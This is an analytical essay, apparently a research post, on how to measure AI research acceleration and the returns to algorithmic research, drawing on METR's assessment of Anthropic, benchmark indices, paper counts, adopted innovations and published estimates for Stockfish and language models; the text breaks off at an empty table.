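Under their assumption, more research labour, human or artificial, can't speed up progress, so progress can't sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. They call this assumption contestable. They also sketch a version in which human labour matters and show that it gives the same forecast if labour and compute slow down together. Both grew quickly in the past, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which of them drove algorithmic progress.

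### The slope of Anthropic's index

The most important use of a benchmark index so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

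News reports sometimes obscured the qualification about well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) opens with the claim that the company is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly, and mentions the qualification only further down.

METR estimates that AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A ratio of slopes suits such an index because it doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, but it does assume that one point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, the top of the scale is stretched, and steady progress could look like an acceleration.

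Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Searching for a change of slope also produces false alarms. When Ho and colleagues tested their own detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

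Anthropic had already used this kind of estimate in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites at least 1.5× from the Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7× from the card for a Haiku model. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9×.

The number also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning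 threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

If the slope of the index doubles, algorithmic progress has more than doubled. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so software must account for the whole increase. If the industry-wide split applies, software used to contribute 0.30 units a year and compute 0.25. If the total doubles to 1.10 and compute still contributes 0.25, software contributes 0.85, or 2.8 times as much as before. Cotra uses similar reasoning to get 2.5 to 3 times. If the slope instead rises by a factor of 1.4, the ratio for all developers, the same calculation gives only 1.7 times.

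The implied speed-up in research labour is larger still. Cotra calculates that if labour and experimental compute matter about equally and only labour has sped up, it must have sped up by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or roughly four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold today because ideas have since become harder to find. The same events therefore count as a twofold, threefold or tenfold acceleration, depending on whether we measure capability, algorithmic efficiency or labour.

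### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would still have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help. METR thinks other factors influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) makes the same point in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

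Nobody outside the two organisations can check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind it. The company had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful here, since they are the closest thing to a direct measurement of A inside a leading lab. Without them, the public has to infer A from an index of test scores.

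A rival explanation is that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after the assessment appeared, notes that the industry's ECI trend roughly doubled its slope in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Ho and colleagues find the same break, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. According to nostalgebraist, this was really an acceleration at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed nothing like it until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor.

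I find this objection hard to dismiss based on the public data. It explains why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers, whose progress had already sped up before the comparison begins. But METR saw much more than the public data and may have had good reasons to reject the objection.

A third possibility is that capability jumped once, with no lasting change in its rate of improvement. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in several ways, including by treating Mythos separately. Mythos is a larger class of model that Anthropic introduced in 2026. The data fit a jump at Mythos quite well if the slope also rises afterwards, to 1.63 times its earlier value. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone. The distinction matters a great deal for a production function because a jump is one unusually productive period, while a steeper slope means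 that research has been producing more ever since.

### Narrow and broad capability

All of these measures lean towards tasks that a computer can check. AI systems could become much better at optimising code and solving mathematics problems without improving as much at other kinds of work. Scores on benchmarks close to AI research would then rise much faster than wider ability, and an analyst who used them as the output would overstate progress.

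Revenue is a rough check on wider usefulness, since customers pay for what helps them. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualised 8× in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at 3× to 4× a year and Anthropic at about 10×. As Anthropic's share rises, total growth speeds up even if neither company grows faster, so these figures don't show that the usefulness of AI in general is increasing faster.

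Cunningham and colleagues reply to the objection about narrow benchmarks that the right output measure depends on its purpose. In the feedback loop, better algorithms produce AI systems that are better at finding algorithms. If those systems can find improvements, progress can accelerate even if they are no better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Whether AI research speeds up depends only on research-relevant capability, although the effect on the wider economy depends on broad capability.

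The reply works only if the benchmarks cover what research requires. It is easy to check whether a change makes training faster, but harder to check how well a system chooses a research direction or recognises that an experiment measures the wrong thing. If AI systems improve only at the parts that are easy to check, the remaining work limits overall progress. Tadepalli therefore uses the time horizon to infer how fast the share of research tasks AI can do is growing, which assumes that the measured tasks are representative.

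METR's November update included tests of judgement, and the models did badly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of METR's own research, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI evaluation, was not surprised that models struggle with open-ended tasks.

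The interviews at Anthropic also support this. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Yet progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled by then, with people still supplying much of the judgement. A benchmark of such tasks can therefore fairly measure research-relevant ability while people do the rest, but it can mislead forecasters who use it to predict what would happen without those people.

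## Can research output be counted in papers, tasks or adopted innovations?

An analyst who distrusts benchmarks can instead count what researchers produce, such as papers, patents, finished tasks, or changes that a lab adopts in its models. Counting requires no answer key or scaling law, and records of papers and patents go back decades. However, it is hard to know how much each item is worth.

### One function and six outputs

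Michael Douglas and Sergiy Verstyuk compared papers and patents with four other outputs in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They used a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining capital and labour:

Y = P K^0.2 L^0.8

Y is output, K is computing power, L is labour, and P is productivity. They fitted average productivity separately for each measure of output. To measure K, they divided each year's US investment in computers by the price of computing, then added up the results after depreciation. They measured L as the number of computer systems analysts and computer scientists working in the United States. Both series cover far more than AI, which isn't a problem if AI's share of each stays constant.

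The exponents come from payroll data for the US scientific research and development services industry, where employees' pay made up about 80% of value added in 2017. If markets are competitive and firms minimise their costs, labour's share of income equals its elasticity, which leaves 0.2 for computing power. Because Douglas and Verstyuk didn't choose this number to fit the output data, a good match would be stronger evidence for the function. But the industry covers much more than AI. By the same reasoning, a lab that spends two thirds of its research budget on compute would have a compute elasticity of about 0.67.

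Computing power doubled roughly every two years, so with an elasticity of 0.2 it would double output every ten years, which is about how often papers and patents doubled. But this calculation ignores workforce growth. If the workforce also grew by 3% a year, output would double about every seven and a half years.

The function fits the two counts best:

| Output | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
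| AI patents per year | 25 | 0.93 |
| AI papers per year | 26 | 0.88 |
| Elo rating of the best chess program | 22 | 0.79 |
| Index of 8,858 task–dataset pairs | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling benchmark | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image classification benchmark | 12 | 0.66 |

R² is the share of the variation in an output that the function accounts for. The values are fairly high even for the index, which doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, about four times as fast as the number of papers. But when a series rises steadily, R² can be high even if the function predicts its growth rate poorly. On a logarithmic scale, a function that gets the average right but predicts only half of the growth rate still has an R² of 0.75.

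The function can't produce such different growth rates from the same inputs. Its exponents add up to 1 and P has no trend, so output has to grow exactly as fast as the combined inputs, which means the returns to research (r) are 1 for every output. If the combined inputs doubled every ten years, dividing output growth by input growth would give an r of 1 for papers and 3.3 to 4 for the index.

Part of this gap arises because the index covers only recent years, and patents have grown about as fast as the index since 2012. AI's share of computing power also seems to have risen. Douglas and Verstyuk note that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was equal to 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. They also cite an estimate that the compute used to train landmark AI models doubled every six months over that period. If K had grown that fast, K^0.2 would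 have doubled every 2.5 years. The function would then fit the index well and papers badly, so which outputs it seems to explain depends on how the analyst measures the inputs.

The outputs also mix flows and stocks. Papers and patents per year are flows, while a chess rating is a stock, because it measures the level programs have reached. If both inputs fell one year, the function would reasonably predict fewer papers, but it would also predict a lower chess rating, even though the best program would be as good as before.

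The index is a kind of weighted count. It rises whenever a model beats the record on a task-dataset pair, by an amount that depends on the percentage improvement, and pairs with more past results get more weight. The index has no ceiling because researchers keep adding benchmarks, but its weights are questionable. A rise in accuracy from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% improvement, while a rise from 90% to 95% counts as less than 6%, although it halves the errors. The formula also divides by the number of pairs introduced over the past year, so if researchers introduced half as many, the same improvements would make the index grow twice as fast.

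The study shows that a simple function can roughly track several outputs over decades. It gives little reason to choose one output over the others, because the function fits papers best in a period when we have other evidence that AI improved much faster than the number of papers grew.

### Why the number of papers can mislead

The Transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, but a count of adopted innovations would give it the same weight as a learning-rate schedule that saves less than 5% of compute. If researchers find fewer large improvements and more small ones, the count can rise while progress slows.

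Publication also depends on what researchers and their employers gain from it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method, so some of the most valuable research of that year went unpublished. University researchers have the opposite incentive because papers help them get jobs and grants, so they may split one result across several papers. If talented researchers move from universities to secretive companies, the number of papers could fall even as research becomes more productive.

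Another problem with counting papers as output is that some studies use them to measure research effort instead. Both uses are defensible, because paper counts rise with the number of researchers and with the number of discoveries. But an analyst who used the same count for both output and effort would always find an r of 1.

AI has made the problem worse by making many countable things easy to produce. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, it was recording 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year, but software surely didn't improve 14 times as fast.

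### Code and agent time inside the labs

Companies can count work that they never publish. In the same June 2026 piece, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024 and started to rise when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

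Merged code is closer to effort than to research output. Researchers use it to run experiments and train models, and a thousand lines may improve a model a great deal or not at all. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

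One reason for the gap is that people use cheap labour for less urgent work. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The work was useful, but Anthropic had long put it off, and it probably did little to make the next model more capable. Valuing it at four years of an engineer's time would exaggerate its contribution to research.

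A similar confusion arose over OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. The figure measures effort, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the figure counts how long agents run, in units of eight hours, and not discoveries or improvements to models. If an agent finished the same work in half the time, the count would fall.

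It isn't always obvious whether a variable measures output or effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) lists lines of code and research experiments as outputs, alongside the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Erdil and colleagues counted tests as effort for Stockfish. In the Jones law, experiments are an input because they use labour and compute, and most don't lead to an improvement. If a lab ran twice as many experiments and found the same number of improvements, counting experiments as output would show that research output had doubled, even though improvements per experiment had halved.

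### The share of tasks that AI can do

OpenAI also reported that its agents completed, without help, about 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them in October, up from 23% in March. This measures the extent of automation, but a lab could automate half of its tasks and make no more discoveries if it spent the saved time on something else or if the remaining tasks limited its progress.

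Even under generous assumptions, the doubling from 23% in March to 46% in October would raise research output by only about 43%. Suppose that these tasks were a researcher's whole job, that agents finished their share instantly, and that people still had to do the rest. Automating 23% of the work would make research 1/0.77, or 1.3, times as fast, and automating 46% would make it 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as fast.

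The success rate also depends on which tasks people hand over. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, so the rate could stay flat while agents contribute more. The rate also varies a lot by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running finished models). If a lab handed over more monitoring of training runs and less inference code, the average would rise without any change in the agents.

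In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how companies allocate compute. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work at the company, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. This share also measures automation, so it doesn't show whether the work improved a model. It also depends on how the analyst weights the tasks. If AI led 26 tasks out of 100, but these took an hour each and the others took ten hours, AI would lead only about 3% of the work by time.

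To make such figures comparable, Epoch AI has suggested a catalogue of AI research tasks modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Companies could sort records of their staff's AI use into categories such as writing experiment code or deciding which experiment to run next, and surveys could ask how much AI speeds up work in each category. But Epoch AI stresses that even a complete list would not be enough, because someone would still have to measure how well AI performs each task.

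Tadepalli writes that developers report different statistics and nobody knows whether these are the most important ones. A common list would help with this problem. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that AI can do is separate from the amount of work it produces per unit of compute. If the share rises while efficiency and compute stay fixed, the lab has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. A forecaster therefore needs both quantities, but a count of automated tasks provides only the first.

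*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and classifies each by whether it tracks automation, AI progress or human oversight. Most of the metrics that companies could easily collect, such as how researchers spend their time and which actions AI systems may take without approval, track automation or oversight. According to the paper's classification, only the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance tracks progress directly. This reduction is the growth of algorithmic efficiency (A).

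Two of the other metrics could still improve a production function. Compute's share of spending on AI research would replace the figure of 0.2 that Douglas and Verstyuk took from a much broader industry. The proportion of AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, that turns out to have defects could help an analyst adjust a count of completed work for quality. If a lab completed twice as many analyses but the share without serious errors fell from 90% to 60%, the number of sound analyses would rise by only a third. Chan and colleagues warn that reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and that some errors are discovered long after publication.

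### Weighting innovations by size

A better count would include only changes that improve a model, and give more weight to those that improve it more. Compute multipliers are a suitable basis for the weights. Because multipliers combine by multiplication, each change's weight should be the logarithm of its multiplier, so that the weights add up to the increase in ln A.

Suppose a lab adopts 10 changes in one year and 30 the next, but the average change is only half as large:

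| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 / Year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted changes | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Average size (ln of the compute multiplier) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Size-weighted output | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Growth factor of A | 2.7 | 4.5 | |

The raw count triples, while the size-weighted output rises by half. If research effort doubled between the two years, the elasticity of output with respect to effort would be ln 3/ln 2, or 1.58, for the raw count and ln 1.5/ln 2, or 0.58, for the weighted one. An analyst who used the raw count would conclude that research has strongly increasing returns, and one who used the weighted count would conclude the opposite. (Both calculations ignore the possibility that improvements got harder to find as A rose.)

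The average change will quite likely be smaller when AI does more of the work. If an agent can write and test a change for a few dollars, changes that save 1% of compute become worth making, even though no researcher would have spent a week on one before. The lab's progress then speeds up, but by a much smaller factor than the number of changes.

Weighting also affects how much credit goes to AI. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. Suppose that in the second year of the example, people found 10 of the changes, averaging 0.10 in size, and AI found the other 20, averaging 0.025. AI would have produced two thirds of the advances but one third of the gain.

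Measuring the sizes of changes is harder than counting them, because their effects often overlap. If two changes fix the same problem, removing either one alone does no harm, so an ablation shows no benefit from either, even though removing both would hurt performance. Adding up separate gains can also overstate the total, as Gundlach and colleagues found. If the second year's 30 changes together delivered only two thirds of the sum of their separate gains, and the first year's 10 didn't overlap at all, size-weighted output would not have risen between the two years.

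Weighted totals also fluctuate more than counts, because a single discovery can dominate a year. Suppose one change supplied half of the first year's gain in the example. Without it, that year's total would have been 0.5, and output would appear to triple instead of rising by half. An analyst with only a few years of data can't easily tell a decline in research productivity from a year without a lucky find.

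### Adoption into a production model

A lab that builds a change into a model it plans to release has usually decided that the change is worth the risk of spoiling an expensive training run. Counting only adopted changes therefore excludes many false or trivial results.

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows why such a filter matters. Agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. It would appear as a major advance in a count of successful experiments but might be missing from a count of methods used in production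 models.

Records in speed contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun need similar caution. In a standard test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading this as a speedup of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already optimised the code that trains production models, so the same skill would speed it up much less.

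Counting adopted innovations has its own biases. A lab may reject a good method because it doesn't fit the existing software, or adopt one because it makes the model safer or cheaper to serve without making training more efficient. Labs also adopt ideas from elsewhere. Google researchers invented the Transformer, so an analyst who counted OpenAI's adoption of it as OpenAI's output would credit the company with research it didn't pay for.

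The number of adopted changes also depends on how much compute the lab has for testing. Some methods, like the Transformer, help more at larger scales, so a lab has to test new methods at several scales, including large ones.

Suppose a lab has enough compute for 20 large tests a year, and half of the methods it tests are good enough to adopt, so it adopts 10 a year. If AI agents then raise the number of promising ideas from 100 to 1,000, the lab will still adopt 10 unless it gets better at choosing which ones to test, and even perfect selection would raise the number only to 20. The count of adopted methods would then mostly reflect the compute available for testing, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the agents had contributed nothing. Better selection could also lead to larger gains per method, which only a weighted count would capture. Something like this may already be happening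 at Anthropic, where employees working with AI have produced far more ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue, and human review of code has become a bottleneck.

Adoption also lags discovery. As in gw's explanation of OpenAI's loss figures, discoveries from a long period may be counted all at once. A constant delay does little harm while growth is steady. For example, if effort doubles every year and adoption takes a year, the analyst compares each year's output with twice the effort that produced it. This lowers the estimate of θ, the constant that sets the overall pace, but doesn't affect r.

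The delay causes larger errors in the estimate of r when growth changes. Suppose the true r is 1, and AI agents suddenly make research effort grow fourfold a year instead of twofold. For the first year, the adopted changes still come from the earlier period, so measured output only doubles. Dividing output growth by effort growth gives an estimated r of ln 2/ln 4, or 0.5. An analyst would report that returns to research had halved while research was speeding up, and would not see the acceleration until the next models came out.

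## How far do published estimates of returns depend on the output measured?

Published estimates of the returns to research (r) rarely use counts as the output. Nearly all estimates for AI and software use some kind of efficiency, yet they range from about 0.3 to 4. Part of this spread comes from the choice of efficiency measure and part from the choice of input.

### The Stockfish study

Among the software fields studied so far, the best data come from the chess engine Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024. On the advice of a major contributor to Stockfish, they measured effort by the number of tests that developers completed each day on Fishtest, the project's shared testing platform. They counted a gain of 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, because doubling the computing time gives the same gain.

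They then found the parameters of the Jones law that make the observed series most probable. Their model allows for sudden jumps, because efficiency leapt in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The best fit has a λ of 0.39 (standard error 0.08), a β of 0.48 (0.07) and an r of 0.83 (0.15).

Dividing the growth rates gives a very different answer. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the ratio is 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. The division works only if growth is steady. Under the Jones law, the growth rate of efficiency itself changes at a yearly rate of

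λ g_R − β g_A = 0.39 × 0.23 − 0.48 × 0.55 ≈ −0.17

At these average rates, efficiency growth would be slowing by about 17% a year. Much of the fast progress is therefore temporary under the fitted model but permanent under the simple ratio.

Using the Elo rating itself as the output would give yet another value of r. Efficiency growth of 55% a year corresponds to about 79 points. For an engine rated 3,000, that is a rise of 2.6%, and dividing by 23% gives an r of 0.11 instead of 2.4. If all ratings were 1,000 points lower, the same engine would be rated 2,000 and r would be 0.17. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

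The Stockfish data also give some evidence that effort affects progress, which many series do not. A model in which tests have no effect fits significantly worse than one in which they do (p = 0.004). For US productivity, the same comparison gives p = 0.13, so we can't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. The Stockfish evidence is still not overwhelming. When Erdil and colleagues fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and predicted the rest, the model with an effect of tests predicted only slightly better. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, so that progress partly causes effort, and the team found no good way to correct for this.

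The choice of input is debatable too. It could arguably include everyone who works on game-playing programs, since chess developers borrow ideas from them. Broad counts often grow more slowly than narrow ones because they start from a higher base, and slower input growth would raise the estimated r.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

For four other fields, the team had a single average rate of progress. They measured effort by the number of people who had published on the subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. The growth in authors below follows from their doubling times and ratios:

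| Field and period | What counts as efficiency | Doubling time | Growth in authors per year | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training compute for a fixed score | 9 months | 89% | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Experience needed to learn a task | 11 months | 58% | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Running time | 2 years | 9% | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Running time | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.51 |

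SAT solvers have the highest ratio even though their efficiency grew much more slowly than that of vision systems, because the number of authors grew so slowly that a modest rate of progress looks like a very high return. Linear programming progressed at about an eighth of the rate of vision, but its ratio is slightly higher than vision's for the same reason.

Erdil and colleagues combined each growth rate with a wide starting distribution, in which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5. For vision, this single observation narrowed the range to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44. That precision depends on the Jones law being right and on the author count being a good measure of effort. One observation is not enough to test either assumption. The output is also uncertain, as the study behind the nine-month doubling time gives a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Across that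 interval alone, the simple ratio for vision would range from 3.3 down to 0.5.

Other measurements of efficiency in the same fields let us change the output while keeping the input fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects several. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The compute needed to run one halved every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. With the same growth in authors, the ratio for vision would be 0.82 or 0.87 instead of 1.45, so the choice of study determines whether it is above or below the threshold of 1.

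The choice matters even more for reinforcement learning. The amount of experience needed to learn Atari games halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score the system had to reach, which gives ratios from 1.8 down to 1.0. OpenAI instead measured the training compute needed, which halved every 4 months for Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. With the same growth in authors, the ratio would be 4.6 for Go and 22 for Dota. OpenAI's measurements are rough and cover short periods, so I wouldn't take a value of 22 seriously. But an analyst who had only the Dota series couldn't have told from the data that it was unusual.

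The choice of fields may also bias the published values upwards, because an economist looking for a good output series is more likely to pick a field where there was progress to measure. Eth and Davidson cite a broad survey of algorithms in which close to half of the classes had hardly become more efficient over several decades. In those classes, r was about zero wherever effort grew.

### Language models and the choice of input

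In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways. Both estimates used training efficiency as the output but had very different inputs.

The first measure of effort, the number of papers on language processing that used deep learning, gave a median r of 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The same method gave 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) for computer vision, a little below the 1.44 that Erdil and colleagues got by counting authors.

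Their second estimate used data on OpenAI since late 2022. In natural logarithms, the company's spending on compute grew by 1.3 a year (3.7×) and its staff by 0.85 (2.3×), while training efficiency grew by about 1.1 (3×). Weighting the inputs by their shares of research spending, about two thirds for compute and one third for staff, gives:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

So the estimate falls by half when the analyst replaces papers with company inputs. Counting only the company's staff would give 1.1/0.85, or 1.29.

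If compute stopped growing, only labour could increase research effort. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, doubling labour alone produces only a third as many doublings of effort as doubling both inputs. The figure to compare with the threshold is then about 0.32, but it depends heavily on compute's share of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which gives a compute share of 59%. A fuller calculation that included equity gave about 75%. The fixed-compute figure is 0.40 with a 59% share and 0.23 with a 75% share.

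Ho and Whitfill doubted both of their input measures because neither covers all the research that contributed to the output. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer of the network, and a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision research that largely produced this idea. Company data leave out universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

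### One estimate, five adjustments

Eth and Davidson considered two outputs for language models. Training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, but this leaves out gains from post-training. The cost of running a model of fixed ability halved about every 4 months, but part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They compromised on a doubling time of 6 months for both kinds of efficiency. For any given input, a 4-month doubling time implies twice the r of an 8-month one. Tadepalli gives Eth and Davidson's overall range for r as 1 to 4.

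Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to correct for such problems one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from the estimate for computer vision and made five adjustments:

| Step | r after the step | What the step changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in vision, compared with the number of researchers | 1.4 | |
| Count the gain in models' abilities | 2.8 | Output |
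| Add improvements from post-training | 4 | Output |
| Allow for experimental compute that no longer grows | 3 | Input |
| Measure efficiency at a fixed level of ability | 1.7 | Output |
| Allow for returns that worsen by 2030 | 1.2 | The returns themselves |

The first adjustment follows from how they define their output. "Software" doubles when a lab can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or gains something equally useful for research. A lab that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model on the same chips, so they judged how many extra copies that improvement is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings of software for each doubling of training efficiency, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. They chose 2, which changes r as much as squaring the output would.

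This judgement has a large effect on the result. Replacing 2 with 1.7 would change the last line of the table to 1.0, and replacing it with 2.5 would change it to 1.5. Without any conversion, the last line would be 0.6, but the threshold would be 0.5 rather than 1, so the forecast would still be acceleration.

The fourth adjustment replaces a nine-month doubling time with OpenAI's 16 months. As chips became more plentiful, researchers could make the easy improvements at each new scale of training. OpenAI's measurement holds performance fixed, so it excludes most of those gains, which would not be available to a lab whose hardware had stopped growing.

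Davidson and Houlden reduced r by only a quarter because experimental compute would no longer grow, whereas Ho and Whitfill's formula reduces it by two thirds. The larger cut would lower Davidson and Houlden's median estimate from 1.2 to about 0.5. They got their range of 0.4 to 3.6 by dividing and multiplying the 1.2 by three, so the range reflects their judgement and is not a statistical interval.

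### Changing only the output

The cleanest comparison comes from Tadepalli, who collected four estimates of how fast efficiency grows and used one figure for the growth of research labour, 0.86 a year. This figure comes from the staff numbers of leading AI companies since late 2022. Dividing each rate by it gives:

| Output | Growth per year (natural log) | r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model at a fixed science score, after hardware gains | 1.17 | 1.36 |
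| Pre-training compute for a fixed loss | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for a fixed vision score | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The lowest rate comes from the experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. Tadepalli gives their total improvement between 2012 and 2023 as 6,930×, or about 2.2× a year, which corresponds to an r of 0.93. This total is about twice the 3,360× mentioned earlier. If the analyst excludes gains that appear only in larger training runs, r falls to 0.10.

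Tadepalli gave half the weight to the cost of running models, because a lab that wants more AI researchers from the same chips needs this kind of efficiency. The other three rates split the remaining half equally. The weighted average is 0.92, which gives an r of 1.07. With equal weights, r would be 0.92, and without the lowest rate it would be 1.26. An analyst could therefore get an r above or below 1 without disputing any of the measurements.

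Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the model's inputs to find out which uncertainty matters most. Of these, 49% led to self-sustaining acceleration, which in this model also requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, against 11% for the growth of research labour and 24% for everything except efficiency growth. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

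These percentages depend on how widely Tadepalli let each input vary. The growth of research labour ranged only from 0.64 to 1.15, which would move the central r from 1.44 to 0.80. But Tadepalli also mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23% a year, which would give an r of 4.4. A wider range for labour would raise its share of the uncertainty. The 95% interval for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, is also narrower than the spread of the four estimates and excludes the lowest rate of 0.09.

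Without that lowest rate, the other three outputs give values of r within 30% of one another. But replacing company staff with sector-wide staff changes r by a factor of four. So I think the choice of input may matter at least as much as the choice of output, unless gains that depend on scale shouldn't be counted.

The periods don't match either. The efficiency series for pre-training covers 2012 to 2023, while most of the staff data start in late 2022. If effort grew more slowly before then, dividing the older progress by the newer staff growth underestimates r. The cost series covers only April 2024 to November 2025, a period that may be too short to show a trend.

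### The published values together

The ranges in this table differ in kind. Erdil and colleagues' ranges for their four fields and Ho and Whitfill's for paper counts are 90% intervals, Tadepalli's is a 95% interval, and both Forethought ranges involve judgement.

| Estimate | Output | Input | Period | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
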